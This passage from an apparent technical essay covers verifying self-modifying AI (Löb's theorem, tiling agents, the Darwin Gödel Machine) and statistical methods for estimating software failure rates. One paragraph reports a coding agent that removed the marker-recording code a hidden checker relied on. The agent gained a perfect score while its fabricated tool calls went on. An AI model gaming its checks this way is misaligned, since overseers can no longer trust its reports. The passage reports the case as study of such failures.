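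Leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber can therefore show that the first rewrite to pass is the best available, given the axioms and the initial search method. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove useful. He thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, since humans couldn't do much in such cases either. But people routinely accept one of the things the machine can't prove. To see this, suppose that the old and new versions of the machine both use the proof system T, and that each may take an action only if T proves the action is allowed.

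1. Before handing over control, the old version must prove that everything the new version does will be allowed.
2. It can't go through the new version's acts one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. It has to argue from the new version's rule.
3. The rule guarantees that T will prove each act allowed. To conclude that each act really is allowed, the old version needs a further premise: if T proves that an act is allowed, then it is allowed.
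4. The old version would have to prove this premise within T. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", T also proves φ itself. So if T proved the premise for every act, it would prove that every act is allowed, including the forbidden ones.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is "0 = 1". If T proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, let alone that everything it proves is true.

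The old version could instead use a stronger system, T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. It could then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor could approve only one that uses a weaker system. A program that rewrites itself every night for ten years would have to start with about 3,650 layers of such axioms and would have none left at the end.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it will approve the construction of successors that reason as it does, so the pattern repeats like floor tiles. They found several ways around the obstacle. One uses an endless sequence of proof systems, each of which can prove the next one trustworthy. It relies on a condition that a computer can check for any particular number but that the systems can't prove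 for all numbers at once. Another lets every version use the same system but weakens what a successor's proofs establish, so that a result about an unspecified number κ counts for the predecessor only as a result about κ − 1. They regarded these as partial solutions and left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

An engineer who only wants every version to obey a safety rule can avoid most of this. A small proof checker can sit outside the part of the system that the software can rewrite, and install a new version only if it comes with a proof that its code never performs the forbidden act and never bypasses the checker. If a version chooses its acts by searching for proofs, it can submit each act to the checker in the same way. None of these proofs relies on the premise that T's theorems are true. People assume that themselves, as they already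 do when they rely on Coq or Isabelle, and it then follows by induction that every version obeys the rule.

Under this arrangement, the software can never replace its checker or its proof system, even with a better one, and the hardware and kernel must protect the checker for as long as the software runs. Every version must also be simple enough to verify. The guarantee covers only the stated rule, whereas a Gödel machine must prove that each change is an improvement.

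Another approach does not require certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It studies agents that maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning one's situation. If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, and its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, because an equally good policy produces the same behaviour without self-modification.

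Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one decision never has to trust a later one. For an agent that decides one step at a time, they have to assume that its separate decisions fit together well, which is close to assuming the trust they set out to explain. They present these results as mathematical sketches that are far from practical use. The theorems also allow an agent to change itself whenever it considers the change exactly as good as staying the same.

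### Replacing proof with benchmark tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement of proof. They dropped it because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, not because of Löb's theorem. For example, another tool may help or hinder a coding agent, depending on how its language model was trained and what tasks it receives.

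Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. At each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on up to 200 if it is among the most promising. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The language model and the search procedure never change.

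After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it received from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its development, so some of the improvement carried over to new conditions. These results are good evidence that the changes helped on average, but much weaker evidence about any particular change. They are no evidence that a later version will keep a property the benchmark doesn't measure.

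A smaller experiment shows how this can go wrong. The language model sometimes wrote out imaginary tool calls, including invented results such as a list of passed tests. Zhang and colleagues had the system evolve agents that would stop doing this. To detect the fault, they inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool. A hidden function then checked the model's ordinary text for the same markers, which could only be imitations there. After two modifications, one agent reached a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The checking function found nothing to count, although the imaginary tool calls continued.

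Requiring a proof might not have prevented this. If the specification had been that no marker ever appears in the model's text, a proof that the altered agent met it might have been valid. Proof removes the uncertainty of testing on a few tasks, but a self-modifying program can exploit a badly chosen specification just as it can a badly chosen score.

Schmidhuber's design lets a program rewrite any part of itself, and some systems come closer to this than the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the agent can also edit the procedure for making modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure defined on an agent's whole line of descendants. It also covers Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task,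 so it may finish with tools that nobody had tested when it began.

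## Estimating a failure rate from tests and operating records

If nobody has proved a program correct, most of the evidence about its reliability has to come from counting its failures in tests and in service. Engineers see almost no failures in a very reliable program, which limits their conclusions far more than their choice of statistical method does.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose a program runs for T hours without failing. If its failure rate is λ, the chance of this is exp(−λT). An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below λ makes the test long enough for this chance to fall to 5%:

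exp(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

A program with a failure rate of λ or worse then has at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same formula works for systems that act on demand, with the probability of failure per demand in place of λ. Demonstrating the 10⁻³ per demand required at Sizewell B with 99% confidence therefore takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, which is feasible.

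Reliability over long unattended operation is harder to demonstrate. A 99% chance of running for ten years without failure requires a failure rate of at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 26 million hours of failure-free testing, which is roughly 3,000 years on one computer or three years on a thousand.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a program that may fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Such a program needs a mean time to failure, μ, of about 10¹⁰ hours. If testers run n copies at once and replace each copy that fails, the expected time to see r failures is μr/n hours. With one copy, the first failure takes 10¹⁰ hours on average, or more than a million years. With ten copies it takes about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies about 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely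 allow more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system.

Even these figures are too low for a useful measurement, because the time of a single failure is a poor estimate of the mean time to failure, μ. The first failure has a 5% chance of coming before 0.05μ and a 5% chance of coming after 3μ.

### Slow systems and fast tests

There is an exception for systems that receive few inputs. Suppose a mission of t hours brings K inputs an hour and may fail with probability at most P. Each input may then fail with probability of about P/(Kt), so testers can expect to run Kt/P tests before they see a failure. If each test takes time R, the expected test time is

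D = RKt/P.

Butler and Finelli calculated D for the same requirement of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours, assuming that every test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs during operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A program that makes one decision a day could therefore reach the ultra-reliable range in little more than a year of testing. Butler and Finelli warned that the table is optimistic. Slow systems usually do more work on each input, so each test takes longer. Testers must also check whether each answer is right, which may take longer than computing it. Lowering the input rate is also not an option for a flight-control program that needs ten inputs a second.

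Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. They expected the main doubts to shift to the test equipment and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. If the oracle consistently misses a certain kind of wrong answer, running more tests will not reveal it.

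They also clarified that their 1993 paper set no fixed limit on how reliable software can be shown to be, though other writers had often credited them with a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. How much an assessor can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for, and a reactor protection program of a few lines is very different from an air traffic control network.

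### Extrapolating from repairs

Testers usually fix the fault behind each failure and continue testing. A reliability growth model uses the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the program has become and how much more it will improve with further repairs. If its predictions were accurate far enough ahead, the finished program would not need 3/λ hours of testing.

These models work reasonably well for modest reliability requirements. No single model is accurate for every program, but Littlewood and Strigini explained that engineers can apply several to the same record and see which ones predicted the later failures best. The tests must represent real use, however, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to turn a prediction for one environment into a prediction for another.

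Butler and Finelli tried the method on six experimental programs. In program A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 at the first recorded stage to 0.00077 at the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures, which implied that each repair divided the probability by about four. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would achieve the 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input that the ten-hour mission requires.

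But testers can repair a fault only after they have found it. The model predicts that the 23rd fault would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. If a version of A1 received one input a minute and were tested at a thousand times its normal speed, finding the last relevant fault would still take 42 years. These estimates assume that the straight line continues through failure rates that no experiment has reached.

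Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty at much lower levels of reliability. They applied a growth model to test data from a command and control system and compared the estimated mean time to the next failure with the total time the system had already run. Some of their figures are below, with both times in the same units.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
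|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 392.5 | 32.0 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490.4 | 41.9 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini consistently saw this pattern in their work. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them reduces the failure rate by less. The last faults to appear would be like those in the IBM systems that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years.

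Most growth models also assume that repairs succeed, or average out the ones that don't. In some large systems, reliability levelled off after many repairs, because the next repair was as likely to make the program worse as better.

### What a clean record shows

Reliability growth models are fitted to failure data, so they can't be applied to a program that has never failed. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics for this case. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about the failure rate λ before the test, and updates it with the results. To represent an assessor with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini gave every positive value of λ equal weight.

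1. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of t₀ hours without failure is exp(−λt₀). The assessor multiplies the weight of each λ by this chance.
2. Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives the probability density t₀ exp(−λt₀).
3. The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of exp(−λt) over this density:

R(t) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−λt) · t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives R = 1/2, so after any period without failure, the assessor has even odds of another failure-free period of the same length. A program that has run for a month without failing has a 50% chance of running for a second month without failing, but less than a 1% chance of running for another ten years. It would need to have run for 990 years without failing to have a 99% chance of ten more.

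This prior is open to criticism because equal weights on every positive number add up to infinity, so they do not form a probability distribution. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the assumption was rather unrealistic, and they also worked out what an assessor with real prior beliefs would need. In one of their examples, the required median time to failure is a million hours, and the program has run for a thousand hours of testing without failure. The assessor can accept the program only if they believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises this to the required 50%.

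Most of the confidence must then come from sources other than the test. A developer might cite the record of the method used to build the product. If the method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and the assessor had no previous opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new product misses its target. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance.

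### Choosing the least favourable prior

Few assessors can justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only the few probabilities that an assessor can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those probabilities gives the least confidence in the claim.

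*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews the simplest case. Before testing, an assessor believes with probability θ that the chance of failure per demand is at most ε, the developers' target. The assessor wants to know how confident to be in a looser bound b after n demands without failure.

The least favourable prior puts the whole of θ exactly at ε, because programs that meet the target are least likely to pass the tests when they only just meet it. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, because this is where an unacceptable program is most likely to pass. Bayes' theorem then gives

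confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Under the formula, an assessor who is 75% sure that a program meets a target of 10⁻⁵ and wants 99% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴ needs about 39,000 failure-free demands, compared with 46,000 for someone who relies on testing alone. The target ε has to be stricter than the bound b. If they are equal, both terms shrink at the same rate, and no amount of testing raises the assessor's confidence above θ.

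This caution can greatly increase the number of tests required. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) starts from a prior that gives equal weight to every failure probability between 0 and 1. With this prior, 4,602 failure-free demands justify a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. The paper then keeps only the probabilities that this prior assigns to a few ranges, such as failure probabilities below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The least favourable prior consistent with those probabilities requires between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands to justify the same claim, depending on where the boundary between the upper two ranges is set.

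When a program fails during the test and its developers repair it, they could restart the count of 4,602 demands or keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that keeping the record is more cautious, even though restarting discards all the earlier successes. With the equal-weight prior, keeping the record raises the total to 9,229 demands. Restarting takes at most 9,204, because the failure comes within the first 4,602 demands and 4,602 successes must follow it.

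### When tests are not independent

The formulas so far assume that the result of one test does not affect the chance of passing the next. Testers of the averaging program could easily violate this assumption by using the same good cable in every test. Every second would then have readings, so 10,000 passed tests would be hardly more informative than one.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes doubt about independence in the calculation by using a model with two unknowns: x, the overall probability of failure on a demand, and y, the probability of failure on a demand that follows a failure. If y equals x, the tests are independent. If y is larger, failures and successes both tend to cluster. In the extreme case where y = 1, a program that passes the first test passes all the rest, so a program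 that fails with probability 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

This can matter even if the assessor thinks it unlikely. Suppose the assessor from the earlier example, who is 75% sure of the 10⁻⁵ target, also gives a 5% probability to positively correlated tests. Under the least favourable prior, confidence in the 10⁻⁴ bound rises to about 90% after 36,000 failure-free demands. It then falls to 85% after 100,000 demands and 9% after 500,000, and continues towards zero.

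Confidence falls because a long perfect record suggests that the tests are not independent. A program that fails on average once in 100,000 independent demands would be expected to fail about five times in 500,000. A perfect record of that length is therefore better explained by tests that all succeed together, which provide little evidence about the program. If the assessor's 75% belief is instead that the program has no faults, a perfect record is expected, and confidence levels off at about 94%.

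The opposite kind of dependence, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, makes almost no difference to the estimate when no failures have been observed. This pattern might occur if testers mixed very hard demands with easy ones, but an unbroken run of successes soon becomes evidence against it.

Salako and Zhao extended the model to records with failures and found that a failure can even help the assessor. In the extreme case, a program that has failed once keeps failing, so a success after a failure rules that case out. Enough further successes can then bring confidence close to certainty. Each extra failure still makes the necessary test much longer, and consecutive failures lengthen it more than isolated ones. An assessor whose confidence falls during a run without failures should check whether the tests are too easy or the oracle is missing failures, since more of the same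 tests won't resolve either doubt.

### Records that leave out the kind of failure

Operating records often show that something failed but not how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies this problem for a safety monitor, a component that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out its planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre.

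The assessor begins with 90% confidence that the monitor meets a strict accuracy target and needs 95% confidence in a looser bound. Whether the record can distinguish the two kinds of failure makes no difference until the monitor fails, but it can make an enormous difference after a single failure.

Suppose the record shows that the failure was a false alarm. If the assessor has assumed only a minimum for the total failure rate, the least favourable prior can be one in which an acceptable monitor makes only the other kind of error. One false alarm then proves that the monitor is unacceptable, so confidence drops to zero and no number of later successes can restore it. An assessor who knew only that some failure had occurred would calculate, too optimistically, that a finite number of successes is enough to restore confidence.

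A slightly stronger assumption avoids this problem. If the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each kind of failure, even one as small as 10⁻¹⁵, confidence can recover, though recovery may still take a very long time. In one case, with about 9 × 10¹¹ successes before the failure, it took about 10¹³ more, roughly a thousand times as many as seemed necessary from the less detailed record. Where the details have been lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest result.

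Even a detailed record can be hard to interpret. If a monitor makes a car brake and no collision follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Somebody has to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulation that may be wrong.

### Self-driving cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the basic testing formula to self-driving cars. They used the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive

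ln(20)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% is much harder, since it takes about 96 deaths to make the random error that small. At the human rate, this means 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles can change considerably with the assessor's prior beliefs. Suppose an assessor thinks the cars may be a hundred times safer than human drivers and uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. If the assessor is initially 50% sure of this, it takes about 273 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. It takes 69 million miles if the assessor is initially 90% sure, and 477 million if 10% sure.

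Doubts about independence can make the goal unreachable. A car may make several mistakes in succession when driving conditions suddenly change, so the results of successive miles are not independent. If the assessor who starts at 90% gives a 5% probability to miles being positively correlated, confidence peaks just below 95% and then declines. Salako and Zhao point out that an assessor can't avoid this problem by counting on fault-free software, because driving software relies on imperfect machine learning.

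Actual fleets are now much larger than 100 cars. Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, the formula would give an upper bound of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate of 2013. But distance is no longer a serious obstacle, because a fleet of 2,500 cars, each driving twelve hours a day at 25 miles an hour, covers nearly 275 million miles in a year.

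Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more common. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same areas, using 56.7 million driverless miles driven up to January of that year. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with suspected serious injuries and with airbag deployments. This is strong evidence about injuries in those cities, although Waymo was studying its own cars. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because a car that avoids most ordinary collisions might still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones.

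All these calculations treat the fleet's miles as repeated trials of one program in one environment. Salako and Muhammad state that their results hold only between significant software updates or changes in driving conditions, and they count further training or a new decision threshold as an update. If the fleet of 2,500 cars receives a significant update every month, each version drives about 23 million miles. An assessor who counts each version separately and sees no deaths can show only that the version's death rate is below about twelve times the human rate.

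The same problem arises when a fleet enters a new city, even if the software hasn't changed. The fleet's overall death rate is an average of the rates in its cities, weighted by the miles driven in each. A fleet could have hundreds of millions of safe miles in dry, sunny cities and still do badly in snow, but this would hardly affect the average until many of its cars drove in snowy cities. If an assessor relies only on local evidence, five million miles without a death in a new city support only the claim that the death rate there is at most 55 times the human rate.

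Discarding all earlier evidence after every change is usually too pessimistic, since most updates leave most of the driving behaviour unchanged. Several researchers have therefore extended conservative Bayesian inference to carry evidence across a change. The assessor has to state how likely it is that the change made nothing worse. Someone who is 95% confident that the old version met the required bound, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse, can be at least 85% confident in the new version before it has been driven. The 90% has to come from evidence about the change itself, such as tests that run both versions through the same situations, because the old version's mileage can't justify it.

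## Predicting failure-free operation over long periods

If a program has a constant failure rate and a 99% chance of getting through a month without failure, its chance of getting through ten years is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%, and its chance of getting through fifty years is about 0.2%. Running the program n times as long raises its survival probability to the power n, so with any constant failure rate above zero, that probability approaches zero as the running time grows.

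In practice nobody knows the failure rate λ exactly, and for a given expected rate, this uncertainty raises the predicted chance of long-run survival. Suppose one assessor is sure that λ is 10⁻⁵ per hour, while another gives equal odds to zero and 2 × 10⁻⁵. Both expect the same rate, but the first gives the program a 42% chance of running for ten years without failure and the second gives it 59%. Over a hundred years the figures are about 0.02% and 50%. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, proved that treating the expected failure probability as the true one never overestimates the chance of survival. The possibility of a lower rate adds more to the forecast than the possibility of a higher one takes away, because each further increase in the rate lowers the chance of survival by less.

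The second assessor's forecast stays above 50% only because λ might be exactly zero. If the two possible values were 10⁻⁶ and 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of survival would still approach zero, but more slowly. A favorable forecast over a very long period therefore requires either a failure rate that keeps falling or a real chance that the program has no faults.

### Removing faults as they appear

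Repairs can lower a program's failure rate. Reliability growth models extrapolate this improvement from past failures, but their predictions are poor far into the future. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit on the failure rate that uses the number of faults, N, that the program had at the start and needs no failure data. They assume that the program's use stays the same, that fault i causes failures at its own constant rate λᵢ, and that programmers correctly repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure.

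1. Fault i remains undetected for t hours with probability exp(−λᵢt).
2. A fault that remains adds λᵢ to the program's failure rate, and a repaired fault adds nothing. The expected contribution after t hours is therefore λᵢ exp(−λᵢt).
3. This is small if λᵢ is large, because the fault has almost certainly gone, and small if λᵢ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever matters. The derivative with respect to λᵢ is (1 − λᵢt) exp(−λᵢt), which is zero at λᵢ = 1/t. The contribution is largest there, at 1/(et), where e is about 2.718.
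4. All N faults together contribute at most N times as much:

expected failure rate after t hours ≤ N/(et).

For a program with 100 initial faults and a million hours of use, the limit on the failure rate is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure every three years. One computer would take 114 years to accumulate a million hours. A thousand computers would take six weeks, but their hours can be added together only if a failure on any copy leads to a repair on all of them. The same program would need about 320 million hours of use to guarantee a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which gives a 99% chance of ten years without failure.

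The limit applies to the expected failure rate, and the actual rate may be higher. If a program's only fault has the least favourable rate, 1/t, the program never fails again once that fault is gone. But the fault has a 37% chance of remaining after t hours, in which case the program still fails at a rate of 1/t, nearly three times the limit.

The formula also limits how far the returns from testing can diminish. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in their test data, where the ratio of total test time to the mean time to the next failure rose from 22 to 70. This ratio is the failure rate multiplied by t, so it should not exceed N/e, where N is the number of initial faults. If the assumptions hold, a ratio of 70 means the software started with at least 190 faults, although testers had seen only 130 failures by then.

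A program reaches the limit only if all its faults have the same failure rate and t is the worst moment for that rate. The failure rates of real faults vary widely, as the IBM figures show. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that if the rates are evenly spread over five powers of ten, the limit is about four times too high.

### Bad repairs and changing use

If a bad repair replaces one fault with another at time c, the new fault contributes at most 1/(e(t − c)), so its effect on the forecast shrinks as t increases. The same reasoning applies to new faults introduced by an upgrade, but it is of little use for a program that rewrites itself every night.

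Programmers may also need to see several failures before they can identify the fault that caused them. If each fault has to cause d failures before programmers repair it, the limit becomes Nd/(et). For an AI agent whose mistakes often go unnoticed, d could be large.

A program's failure rate can temporarily exceed the limit when its use changes. When a program enters a mode of operation for the first time, it still has all the faults that only that mode can trigger, so its failure rate may jump. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the limit to apply again once the program has spent time in every mode. A flight computer eventually does that, but an agent on the open internet may keep receiving new kinds of input for as long as it runs.

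The researchers compared the limit with several failure records. In an experiment with 31 known faults and stable inputs, most times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum average. The one far below it came from a fault that a repair had introduced. For the Tropico-R telephone switch, the mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum, but it dropped late in the record, apparently because new sites used the switch differently. These comparisons are encouraging but were not true forecasts, because the researchers based N on the faults that engineers had already found. A developer has to estimate N in advance, and if the true number is twice the estimate, the true limit is also twice the calculated one.

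Even with perfect repair, this reasoning can't guarantee survival for ever. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, considered a program that starts with one fault and runs for T hours under the same repair policy. It then gets through another t hours if programmers have already removed the fault or if the remaining fault causes no failure:

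R = 1 − exp(−λT) + exp(−λT) exp(−λt).

For any fixed λ, the survival probability levels off above zero as t increases. But λ is unknown, and the value that gives the lowest survival probability gets smaller as t increases. Using the worst λ for each t, the survival probability is 75% when t equals T, 28% when t is ten times T, and eventually close to zero. If the program starts with several faults, the survival probabilities for the separate faults multiply, so with two faults the 75% becomes 56%.

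The result changes when the expected number of faults is below one. If nine out of ten such programs have no faults and the tenth has one, the expected number is 0.1, and the probability that a program picked at random runs without failure never falls below 90%, however long it runs.

### The probability of fault-freeness

Let p be an assessor's probability that a program has no fault that could cause the failure in question. A fault-free program survives any period, so

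R(t) = p + (1 − p) × (chance of surviving t if the program has a fault).

As t grows, the second term goes to zero, leaving p. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To have a 90% chance of handling all of them without failure, it must have a probability of failure per demand of about 10⁻⁵. A 90% probability that the system is fault-free also gives at least a 90% chance, even over a million demands.

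Unlike a failure rate, p doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. If the averaging program handles an empty second correctly, it does so whether a site's cables are good or bad. So p stays the same at a new site, provided the site has the same range of inputs and requires the same responses.

But p does not determine how often the program would fail if it had a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo describe an aircraft program that an assessor believes, with 90% probability, to have no fault that could cause a catastrophe. If the program did have such a fault, and the fault gave every flight a 1% chance of catastrophe, the 10% probability of a fault would make the risk on the first flight one in a thousand, which nobody would accept. Evidence from failure-free operation can rule out such high failure rates.

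Suppose the program has already run for t₀ hours without failing. The assessor can defend p but has no particular belief about the failure rate of a faulty version, so conservative Bayesian inference applies. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the least favourable prior puts the whole of 1 − p on a single rate. Let x be the chance that a program with this rate survives t₀ hours. It survives 2t₀ hours with probability x², so the chance of another t₀ hours without failure is

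R = [p + (1 − p)x²] / [p + (1 − p)x].

If x is close to 0, a faulty program would almost certainly have failed already. If x is close to 1, a faulty program would hardly ever fail. In both cases R is close to 1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum lies at x = √p/(1 + √p), where

R = 2√p/(1 + √p).

With p = 0.9, this gives 97.4%. The least favourable program is one that fails on average about once in 1.4t₀ hours, often enough to matter but rarely enough to have a fair chance of passing the test. The same method gives minimum survival probabilities for other periods:

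| Probability of fault-freeness | Another t₀/10 | Another t₀ | Another 10t₀ | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation gives equal weight to every positive failure rate. On that assumption, software that has run for a time t₀ without failure has only a 50% chance of running for another t₀ without failure, and a 9% chance of running for another 10t₀. An assessor who instead saw a 50% chance that the software had no faults would forecast a much higher probability of failure-free operation over the long run.

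A uniform prior treats every probability of failure per demand between 0 and 1 as equally likely for a faulty program. This is also much less cautious than the worst case, because a short run of successes nearly rules out that the program is faulty. With p = 0.9 and 1,000 successful demands, the uniform prior gives more than a 99.99% chance of another 1,000 successes, compared with 97.4% in the worst case.

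A single failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the program has a fault and reduces p to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because when a product with a reputation for perfection fails, its owners normally withdraw it, repair the fault and assess the result as a new product.

Aircraft regulators may already reason this way without saying so. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software at a much lower level. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that meeting more objectives mainly increases confidence that the software has no serious faults. All the aircraft of one type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights over their lifetime, but only about a thousand test flights may take place before certification. The regulator's first forecast,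 however, needs to cover only a few aircraft for six months. If nothing fails, those flights increase t₀ and support a forecast for a larger fleet over the next six months.

This process doesn't improve the forecast made before the first flight, which still has a guaranteed minimum close to p for the whole lifetime. It lets the regulator stop operation if a failure occurs, although by then the failure may have killed people.

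### A second channel that may be perfect

Few large programs are likely to be fault-free, but a large program can work alongside a very small one. In many protection systems, a complex channel A does the normal work and a simple channel B brings the system to a safe state if A fails dangerously. The system fails dangerously only if both channels fail on the same demand.

If both channels have faults, engineers can't simply multiply their probabilities of failure, because a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied the case in which B is "possibly perfect". Write a for the probability that A fails on a demand and b for the probability that B has any fault. B either has a fault or doesn't before the demand arrives, so these two probabilities can be multiplied:

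P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault) = a × b.

The inequality is cautious because it assumes that a faulty B fails whenever A does.

An assessor has to estimate both numbers, and the estimates may depend on each other. If engineers misunderstood a requirement, for example, A may be unreliable and B faulty for the same reason. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, also address this difficulty. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains a simple remedy, which reserves a probability C for common causes and assumes that both channels fail when one occurs. The probability of system failure is then

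C + (1 − C) × a × b,

with the assessor's mean estimates in place of a and b. If C is 10⁻⁵, the limit on such claims in Britain's nuclear industry, and a and b are both 10⁻³, the result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Common causes account for ten-elevenths of this, so further testing of A would achieve very little.

The arrangement is particularly useful over long periods. Ignoring common-cause failures, the chance that the system never fails dangerously is at least the chance that B is fault-free, which is 99.9% in this example. This bound doesn't depend on A's reliability, so A could even contain a learned component. However, the system needs a safe state, and B must reliably recognise when to use it. The bound also doesn't cover continued operation, since a spacecraft that shuts itself down safely has stopped working.

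### What could justify a value of p

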